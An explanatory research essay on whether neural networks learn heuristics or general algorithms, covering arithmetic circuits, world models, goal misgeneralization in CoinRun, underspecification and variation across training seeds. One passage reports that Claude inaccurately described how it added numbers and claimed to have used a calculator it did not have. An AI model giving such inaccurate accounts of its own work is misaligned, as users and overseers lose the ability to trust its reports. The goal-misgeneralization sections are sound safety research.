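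*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could in principle find the answer by moving six places around that circle. When the researchers transferred the relevant activity from month questions to ordinary addition problems, the model output the expected sum in more than 60 percent of cases, including those where the output was 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

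Most of layer 18's contribution to sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours comes from 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the neurons in its MLP. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer left it at 86 percent. Each of the 28 belongs to a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neurons for each circle contribute vectors in its plane that together point to the position of the sum.

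These periods also explain how 14 can turn into 114. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The circles therefore determine only the last two digits, and the hundreds must come from somewhere else.

In another test, the researchers moved the sum to a different position on the circles, and the model's answer changed to match. Some of the researchers work at the interpretability company Goodfire, whose account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, cautions that they had to amplify the signals to many times their natural strength. It calls the explanation compelling but incomplete.

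### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Researchers at Anthropic found another arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses this finding as one of its main examples.

The Anthropic researchers traced these paths with a second network, which they had trained to imitate Claude's MLPs using units that are easier to interpret. The unit for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that did not pose an arithmetic problem. For example, it helped Claude predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, since 1959 + 36 = 1995.

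Differences between models cannot explain why Nikankin's group found heuristics and Kantamneni and Tegmark found trigonometry, because both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A better explanation is that they described much of the same activity at different levels. For 36 + 59, the positions on the circles correspond to simple rules:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | The same information as a rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
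| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | The sum is about 95 |

The last row gives only an approximate value because neighboring numbers are very close together on the largest circle. A neuron that responds to multiples of 5 is a remainder heuristic in Nikankin's classification, but it could equally be part of the circle with period 5.

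The descriptions still differ on whether the rules have a common structure. In a bag of heuristics, each rule works independently. Feucht and colleagues found neurons that work in groups, and the model uses the same groups for dates and times as for plain numbers. Because these few dozen neurons handle thousands of different problems, they are closer to a general algorithm than to a bag of heuristics.

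A model's accuracy still depends on how precisely it carries out the procedure. On sums of numbers below 100, Llama-3.1-8B got 98 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. Errors can also arise after the addition. On month questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", its internal sum was right in 63 percent of the tests, but it failed to convert that sum (30 in this example) into a month.

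Some of the disagreement is probably real. Nikankin and colleagues regard representations on circles as only part of a more complex mechanism, and they studied larger numbers and all four operations. The experiment that left only 28 neurons active in layer 18 kept all the other layers working, and most of the neurons in Nikankin's circuit are in later layers. A model could add compactly on circles and then use many narrow rules to turn the result into an answer. This would fit both sets of findings, but neither group tested it.

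### Orbits, board games and taxi rides

Outside arithmetic, the debate is about whether a model that predicts sequences well has also learned what generates them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. Newton's laws had generated the orbits, but geometric patterns such as Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict them.

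The researchers then trained the model further, on a small set of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had already been using Newton's laws, it should have learned this task easily. Instead, its predictions were poor, and the law of gravity that best described them changed from one sample of data to another and did not resemble Newton's. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics.

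They also developed a general version of this test and applied it to networks that predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labeled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. After repeating this with many sets of labels, they calculated two scores:

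- the probability of the same prediction for two games that lead to the same board
- 1 minus the probability of the same prediction for two games that lead to different boards

A network that relies on the board should do well on both. One that always predicts 0 would score a perfect 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The Othello networks tended to group games by their legal next moves rather than by the complete board. Similarly, separate work from 2024, which Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that an Othello network predicted legal moves using many heuristics.

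These tests show which distinctions a network readily uses when it learns something new. A network could track the whole board even if the legal moves are easier for it to use in a new task. Vafa and colleagues tested behavior because large networks are hard to interpret and their internal representations may not predict what they do with new data.

The two approaches led to conflicting conclusions about the same model. In 2024, Vafa and other collaborators trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The most accurate one made legal turns 99 percent of the time, but the map implied by its routes included impossible streets. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

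Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside that model. They could make the model's next move go to the destination by changing its internal position to an adjacent intersection. This worked at least once for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test. In another test, they set the position and gave the model a move. The signal for the correct next intersection increased the most for 76.6 percent of streets and was among the five largest increases for 93.3 percent.

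The model made illegal turns because it lost track of its position on this map. It has to represent 4,516 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their signals overlap. A typical ride started 9 moves from its destination in training and 32 moves away in the test. Late in a long ride, when the destination was still far away, the signal for the true position weakened, and the signal for a wrong intersection could exceed it. The model made an illegal move in 8.5 percent of test rides. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference made illegal moves much less likely.

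In this model, too, intersections with the same legal moves had similar representations. A network can group by legal moves and still have a complete map, so finding this grouping in the Othello networks does not prove that they lacked a representation of the board. However, the taxi results do not refute the orbit experiment, which used a different network, and nobody has reported finding Newton's law inside that network.

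The taxi model also combines memorization with a general procedure, two solutions that are easy to treat as alternatives. It has to memorize the streets of Manhattan because no rule generates them. The general procedure is to update the taxi's position after each turn, which the model does reliably only on rides like those in its training data. This procedure may need many layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that making transformers deeper substantially improved their results on taxi rides, while making them wider hardly helped.

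### The argument that heuristics are all there is

Some people conclude from such findings that a language model is only a bag of heuristics. Each attention head or neuron does something simple, and researchers who look inside models keep finding narrow rules. On this view, a model that appears to reason is combining stored patterns and will fail on problems those patterns don't cover.

The claim that a language model is a bag of heuristics can't be tested if there is no limit on how many heuristics the model may contain or how they may interact. Any computation consists of simple steps, just as a computer processor consists of logic gates that each follow a trivial rule, so every possible program would be a bag of heuristics. The claim becomes testable if a bag means many narrow rules with no single procedure behind them. We would then expect a model to have separate rules for adding numbers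 and adding months. Llama-3.1-8B shares neurons between the two tasks, which is evidence against the claim, at least for that model.

The evidence is also biased toward heuristics, because a neuron that responds to even numbers is easier to recognize than a procedure spread over many layers. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves. Their search therefore could not have identified a kind of structure that nobody had thought of.

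Queloz and Beckmann use the term "heuristic exclusion fallacy" for concluding from the presence of a heuristic that no sound procedure is at work. Their example is Claude's addition, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, neither of which is enough alone. Whether such a combination is sound depends on how precise the estimate is. The sum 36 + 59 ends in 5, and numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the right one is closest to the estimate only if the estimate is off by less than 5. Here it was off by 3. If the estimates become less precise for larger numbers, the same combination will start to fail.

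Finding one circuit also does not rule out others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with no parts in common can perform the same task. Its experiments searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small circuit sufficient for a task, while discouraging reuse of connections. The resulting circuits had little overlap.

Such backups can mislead experiments that switch off one component at a time. If either of two components is enough, removing one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that one can find them by disrupting the whole computation and restoring one component at a time. That method misses components when all of them are necessary, because restoring only one is not enough.

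The arithmetic circuit in Nikankin's study could therefore exist alongside an algorithm that the researchers did not find. Removing a few heuristic neurons reduced accuracy to near zero, so the model probably has no separate method for solving the same problems. But those neurons could themselves be part of an algorithm, as the results on circles suggest.

Reliable and unreliable mechanisms can also compete within a model. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 experiment on balancing parentheses in which strengthening the reliable components raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent. The model already contained a good method, but worse ones had outweighed it. GPT-2, by contrast, classified film reviews accurately, but partly by using the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad films.

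All of these findings come from fairly small models. Even the 2026 studies used GPT-2, networks of similar design and Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that other models work in the same way. Models that split numbers into separate digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must work differently because they have to combine the digits before or during the addition. The effect of size is hard to predict. A larger model has more room to memorize cases, but also to form general circuits for rare tasks, which a smaller model would not have room for.

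### One pass and many steps

The findings on arithmetic concern a single pass through the network. With a chain of thought, each pass can build on the results of earlier ones.

A model can use heuristics in every forward pass and still carry out a general algorithm over many passes. For example, a model that knows only the single-digit sums and the rule for carrying can do column addition by looking up one digit of the answer and any carry at each step, then writing them down before the next.

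Tests of GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet, found signs of both memorization and step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it was unusually accurate for a shift of 13, by far the most common shift in online text, which suggests memorization. But it also tended to do better on small shifts than on large ones, as would be expected if it moved through the alphabet step by step and sometimes made a mistake.

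Written steps can also be misleading. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described column addition with a carry, but it had found the answer another way. In another case, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it did not have one. Steps that a model writes before its answer can contribute to the computation, because later passes use them as input, but they may not describe it accurately.

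An experiment by Venhoff and colleagues, which Queloz and Beckmann summarize, suggests that training in reasoning mainly adds reliable control over when to use moves the model can already perform. The researchers divided the written reasoning of a trained model into moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. The activity patterns for these moves already existed in the base model, the version before training in reasoning. A simple classifier that chose the next move and nudged the base model toward it closed most of the gap between the two models. This is consistent with the idea that reward strengthens what a model can already do.

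Outside checks can prevent errors from building up over a long chain of reasoning. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Without checks, the chance of a fully correct argument is about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰. If a program checks every step and the model retries each failed step until it passes, the model needs about 20,000 attempts on average. This works only if the program can judge each step separately and the model has some chance of getting each one right.

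### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

In 2024, Nikankin and colleagues suggested that improving language models' mathematical abilities might require fundamental changes to training and architecture. A stronger version of this view is that models built from heuristics cannot produce long, original and correct reasoning.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed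 it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude could not have memorized the proof, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. If Claude's individual passes rely on heuristics, a system can still reason at this level while using them.

That system included Alpöge and Lean as well as the model. Alpöge guided the approach, though he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Lean guaranteed that the result was correct, however Claude arrived at each line. The proof therefore does not show whether Claude uses a general algorithm in a single pass, and Claude could still make mistakes when adding two large numbers that way.

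A proof checker cannot be used to choose which steps to try, because it accepts every valid step, including useless ones. If a proof involved 50 decisions with ten valid options each, and only one sequence of choices worked, random choices would succeed once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. Claude and Alpöge must have chosen far better than chance on a problem that no one had solved, and they may well have relied on heuristics to do so. Heuristics suit this role because the checker tests every step, so a bad suggestion only leads to another attempt. In single-pass arithmetic, a bad heuristic can directly produce a wrong answer.

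## Predicting behavior after a distribution shift

A model's accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is separate from how well an observer can predict its outputs, including its mistakes. Suppose a network adds the columns of two-digit numbers separately and never carries. It gets about 55 percent of random sums right, but an observer who knows the rule can predict every output, such as 75 for 47 + 38. Another network might get 90 percent of the same sums right without the observer being able to predict which ones it will get wrong.

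Foresight therefore depends on what the observer knows as well as on what the network has learned:

| | The observer knows the procedure | The observer does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | A network adds without carrying. The observer can name each wrong answer in advance. | Some parenthesis networks accept ")(" and others reject it. Their ordinary test scores are nearly the same. |
| General algorithm | A two-layer transformer finds connections by matrix powering alone. The observer expects it to miss connections longer than nine steps. | A sorting network also works on long lists. On short random lists it looks the same as networks that fail on long ones. |

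Someone who knows the procedure can predict the failures in both rows. Without that knowledge, they would have only the test scores, which did not distinguish the networks in either example on the right.

### The case for general algorithms

There is a plausible argument that general algorithms are easier to predict. A network that has learned to add outputs the sum, so anyone with a calculator can predict its answer without looking inside it. To predict a bag of heuristics, the observer would have to know every rule and how strongly it counts. The argument relies on four premises:

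1. The observer knows the right answer, or at least what a right answer looks like.
2. The new inputs are within the range that the algorithm covers.
3. Nothing else in the network changes the output.
4. The algorithm solves the problem that the observer has in mind.

People often use a model because they can't work out the answer themselves. In that case, they can predict only some properties of its output. Someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose even though they can't predict its moves. Such a prediction is still useful when it covers the property that matters, such as whether a list comes out in the right order.

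The range is a problem because an algorithm can fail abruptly. An observer who tested the two-layer graph transformers only on paths of up to eight steps would have seen no decline in performance as a sign of the limit. The failure is easy to predict if the observer knows the limit.

A network can also contain both an algorithm and a heuristic, as semi-grokked networks do. Suppose the algorithm adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a heuristic adds up to 2 to the score of a wrong one. The network makes no mistakes as long as that holds. If a shift in the inputs raises the heuristic's contribution to 4, the network chooses the wrong answer, even though the algorithm works as well as before. Something similar happened to the graph-search networks that failed when node degrees reached the top of their training range.

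### Skilled pursuit of the wrong target

The last premise can fail even when the other three hold. In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills after a distribution shift but acts as if it had a goal other than the one training rewarded.

The standard example is CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still got through the levels skillfully but generally ignored the coin and went to the right end.

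An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate has to be compared with a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent of this kind on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them, compared with 55.5 percent for a crude program that only moved right, sometimes jumping or ducking. The researchers think the agent's small lead came from avoiding obstacles. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

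At least three goals fit the training levels equally well: reaching the coin, reaching the end wall, and moving right. To distinguish between the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. After that test, an observer could predict the agent's behavior quite well, although the agent was no better at collecting coins.

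Looking inside the agent could have misled the observer here. The agent includes a "critic", a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. An observer who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Color and shape had both identified the goal during training, so the agent's preference for color came from its inductive bias.

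More varied training reduces the problem. When 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents did much better at finding coins anywhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was also enough. But in a maze where the target was always near one corner, agents kept relying on its location until the area where it could appear was quite large. So the amount of variety that works in one game doesn't reliably predict how much another game needs.

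Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity after training. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward and constructed two candidate goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and going right. A person then looked at an image for each goal and picked the correct one. After that single choice, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, compared with 65.4 percent when it pursued both goals at once. The method is proprietary, and it requires access to the new conditions before anyone relies on the agent in them.

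The agents in Langosco's experiments failed in the same way whatever random seed the researchers used to set the starting weights and other random choices in training. Retraining an agent with a different seed and comparing the copies would therefore have given no warning of the failure.

### Same score, different heuristics

Heuristics make a model's behavior after a distribution shift only partly predictable. Each heuristic fails where its cue stops indicating the right answer, so an observer who knows the cue can predict where to expect errors. It is harder to predict how many, because the network may rely on the heuristic strongly, weakly or not at all.

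McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much behavior after a distribution shift varies between training runs in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On held-out examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93 percent of the answers.

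The researchers then used sentence pairs that defeat a particular heuristic, which is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. In each row below, the right answer is that the first sentence does not imply the second, and guessing would get half of the pairs right:

| Sentence pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |
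| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" / "The doctors saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |

Knowing the heuristic would have been enough to predict the first row, where every model was wrong almost every time. It is much less useful for predicting the other rows, where some models got most pairs right and others got hardly any right.

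*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on these 100 models that examined whether the loss stays low between one model's weights and another's. The models that used sentence structure were in one low-loss region and those that mostly ignored word order were in another, nearly the same two groups found from their answers. This fits McCoy and colleagues' suggestion that training has many equally good minima and that small chance differences determine which one a model reaches.

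### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently on data from a different distribution.

One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. At first, infections grow at a rate of

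β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the rate is 0.2 per day, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. Early data can't distinguish the two. But if nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the first version predicts a peak with 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second a peak below 5 percent. Both use the right equations, so underspecification can affect a general procedure as well as a heuristic.

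D'Amour and colleagues then retrained large networks with different seeds. They compared the spread of results on ordinary tests with the spread on stress tests, which check a specific behavior on specially chosen inputs:

| Models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 |
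| 30 larger image classifiers | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 |
| 100 BERT models judging sentence similarity | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |

The last row covers a shortcut based on gender. The researchers checked whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and compared such ratings with US employment figures. Among models that judged ordinary sentences equally well, some followed the employment figures much more closely than others.

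Models' scores on ordinary images had little or no correlation with their scores on distorted images, so choosing the model with the best ordinary score would not have helped with the distorted ones. Ten copies of a medical model that detects eye disease had similar problems. Their results differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images.

Variation between seeds after the shift also helps show why a model uses a shortcut. If the shortcut achieves lower training loss than the general algorithm, training favors it in every run, and all runs should fail in the same way. Wide variation suggests that the two achieve similar loss, so small random differences can determine which one a model learns. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, because a shared inductive bias can produce it even when the losses are equal. In CoinRun, running right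 and seeking the coin earned the same reward, yet agents in every run learned to run right.

Part of any spread in scores comes from the test itself, because a finite set of questions will by chance suit some models better than others. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each trained 1,000 times on the same task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated spread in its true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so only its runs differed much in what they had learned. McCoy's spread of 66 points is far too wide to be mainly test noise.

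### Seeds in newer language models

Training a language model repeatedly is expensive, so the best evidence comes from small models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten random seeds for each size. Models of the same size had similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss had spiked during training.

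The individual answers agreed much less. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25 percent, this means that two models gave the same answer to about 62 percent of the questions. A score for one run therefore predicts another run's score much better than it predicts that run's answers.

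*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more similar, then diverged. Later in training, larger models became more similar again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as one would expect if scarce data leave more to chance.

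The problem also affects the fine-tuning of language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating a training run with only the seed changed. Scores on a benchmark of 1,000 questions varied between runs by about twice the 3.4-point margin that comes from the choice of questions. Researchers who compare two training methods with one run each could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the method.

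These studies measure how much outputs differ between runs. Such differences don't necessarily mean that one run learned an algorithm and another a heuristic, because two sets of heuristics can also produce different outputs. McCoy's experiment is stronger evidence for that distinction because its sentence pairs target a known rule.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A single model can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually choose tokens at random according to the probabilities they compute. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies between attempts. They used the bias-variance decomposition, but averaged over repeated attempts by one trained model instead of over different training samples.

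Suppose a model fails a task with probability q, and its score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected squared error is

q = q² + q(1 − q),

where q² is the squared bias and q(1 − q) is the variance. The researchers call the share of the total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Two models can each get 20 percent of yes/no answers wrong in different ways. If one always fails on the same fifth of the questions, its errors are all bias and its incoherence is 0. If the other has a 20 percent chance of failing on every question, its variance is 0.16 out of a total error of 0.2, so its incoherence is 0.8. An observer can learn to avoid the questions the first model gets wrong, but asking the model again doesn't help. The observer can't predict which questions the second model will get wrong, but taking a majority vote of five independent attempts raises its accuracy from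 80 to 94 percent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, generally with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because hard questions take longer, the researchers checked whether difficulty alone explained this by dividing the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was considerably less consistent but about as accurate.

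Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions tended to become less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Their total error still fell, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

A model that makes inconsistent errors may still have a general algorithm. Even with a sound method, occasional random slips add up over many steps and produce different mistakes on different attempts. The link between inconsistent errors and longer reasoning is consistent with this, but Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the mechanism.

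The researchers conclude that future failures of capable models on hard tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion depends on the choice of tasks. All the tasks with a measurable bias had a clear right answer, and they believe none had a seriously misspecified goal. When the training objective is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. CoinRun and reward-seeking are closer to that case.

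### Simple rules in changing conditions

Two comparisons from finance and public health test Gigerenzer and Brighton's advice to use simple rules when conditions may change unpredictably.

In the portfolio study mentioned earlier, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, found that optimizing models did not consistently beat an equal division of money. A two-asset example in *1/N* (2006), an earlier draft, shows why. Suppose both assets really return 8 percent a year, are equally risky, and have a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. If an investor estimates the first return at 9 percent by mistake, the optimal weights become proportional to

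9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91.

Scaled to sum to 1, these are 635 percent and −535 percent. An error of one percentage point has produced an absurd portfolio, in which the investor bets more than five times their wealth against one asset to buy the other.

The basic optimizing model would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. In simulations, optimization did better when the records were long, there were few assets, and the best possible portfolio was much better than the equal one. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) repeated the comparison in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* and found that equal division is still hard to beat.

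This is only indirect evidence about the effect of market changes. The 3,000-month requirement comes from estimation error, which would exist even if markets never changed. Market changes make the problem worse because nobody can collect 250 years of data that still describe the present market.

Google Flu Trends is a more direct test of prediction after a change. It used the frequency of certain web searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. The first version selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries. It missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, so Google increased the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. In February 2013 it was reportedly predicting more than double the official figure, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*. Google shut it down in 2015.

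*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with the rule that this week's share will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. But the official figures are revised later, and forecasters have only the first version when they make their predictions. With those first figures, the rule was off by 0.27 and Google Flu Trends by 0.42. A regression that used only last week's share did slightly better, with an error of 0.24.

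Google's model relied on two patterns that would be called shortcuts in a neural network, and the researchers suggest it failed because both stopped holding. It had learned that flu comes in winter, but swine flu spread in summer. It also treated searches as a sign of illness, and news reports may have led healthy people to search out of curiosity.

Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity explains the result and points to adaptability instead. One of Katsikopoulos's own tests supports him. A rule that repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier is just as simple, but its average error was 0.73 points, almost twice that of Google Flu Trends. Last week's figure was a good guide because flu usually changes little in a week, though it can differ greatly from year to year.

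The last-observation rule's errors are also easy to predict. Each error equals the latest weekly change, so the rule is always a week late at a turning point. If the share of flu visits doubles from 2 to 4 percent in a week, the rule predicts 2 percent. It works badly when large changes happen between reports or when the forecast is for several months ahead.

Neither this rule nor equal division learns from past data, so neither has learned weights that a change in conditions could make obsolete. Training selects a neural network's heuristics for their fit to the training examples, so they can fail when conditions change. Telling stars from moons by position is a very simple heuristic, but it failed completely when the objects moved. Simplicity makes a rule more reliable after a shift only if the regularity it depends on still holds.

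### Continued training after the shift

Developers can also train a model further when conditions change, and what it learned earlier may help or hinder that training. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) studied this with chains of variables that each take one of two values. Statements in random order each set a variable to the previous variable's value or to the opposite value. The researchers trained models on chains of four variables and tested them on chains of six.

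They compared BERT, which has separate weights in every layer, with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, much like a looped transformer. Both learned the four-variable chains. On the fifth and sixth variables, BERT's accuracy was at chance (50 percent), while ALBERT did well. In smaller versions of the models, ALBERT's attention mostly went from each statement to the one before it, as in a step-by-step procedure. BERT's later layers concentrated on a single token in the first statement, which suggests a shortcut. The researchers caution that they have not shown that these attention patterns cause the behavior.

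The models then trained on a second and a third version of the task, in which a different symbol meant "flip". ALBERT learned the later versions faster than the first. BERT benefited less, and one of its four runs failed to learn the new versions at all. But both models forgot each earlier version almost completely. Their accuracy on it was near zero, well below chance, so they were probably answering as if it were the new version. A general solution to one task did not protect ALBERT from forgetting. In the smaller models, mixing in 1 percent of the old examples nearly eliminated the forgetting.

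The models had more trouble combining what they had learned. In another experiment, the smaller models trained on separate sets of symbols and were tested on chains that mixed symbols from all the sets. On the fifth variable, ALBERT got about 35 percent right, slightly above chance for this test. Keeping some old examples raised this to nearly 60 percent, compared with 85 percent for a model trained on mixed chains from the start. When the researchers combined the sets step by step during training, ALBERT came close to that 85 percent. BERT finished its training on the same mixed chains but still did worse than a BERT trained on them from the start, apparently because its early shortcut had become entrenched.

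Although the models are small and the task is artificial, the result is a reason to examine how a model learned as well as its latest training data. Two models that finish training on the same examples can behave differently because of what they learned earlier.

### Evidence to gather before relying on a model

Predicting a model's behavior after a shift first requires knowing how the new inputs will differ from the training data, because a shift matters only if it affects something the model uses. Moving the coin didn't affect the CoinRun agent's ability to get through a level, but the coin was no longer where the agent was heading.

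D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. The first compares accuracy across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. The second uses data from a new source, such as an unfamiliar camera. The third, the most specific, changes one feature of an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. It is the best way to identify the procedure a model uses, but the observer has to suspect a particular shortcut to choose which feature to change.

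If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 passes, for example, it could still fail about three times per thousand inputs. This limit applies only to inputs from the same source as the tests, so it does not cover a further shift.

The tests must also be run on the model that people will use. McCoy's 100 models show that results for one training run may not hold for the next, so a retrained or updated model needs new tests. Each question must also be asked several times to find out whether errors are consistent. If they are, the observer should look for the cue that causes them. Otherwise, voting or an outside check may help, provided that nothing irreversible happens between attempts.

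Evidence from inside the network is most useful for determining the range of inputs a procedure covers. As the parenthesis experiment showed, this evidence should include interventions made while the network processes unfamiliar inputs. The CoinRun critic shows that an internal signal may not control behavior.

Observers can test their understanding of a model by writing down the outputs they expect before seeing the actual ones. A useful forecast specifies the wrong answers the model will give. If observers think a network adds without carrying, predicting 75 for 47 + 38 is a much stronger test than predicting an error. The forecasts should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as assuming that the model is always right.

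People also form such expectations informally. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes a survey of how people revise their beliefs about a model's performance on one question after learning how it did on another. Someone who sees a model solve a hard problem may assume that it can solve easier ones. That assumption would have been wrong for the two-layer transformers that handled random graphs but failed on two simple chains.
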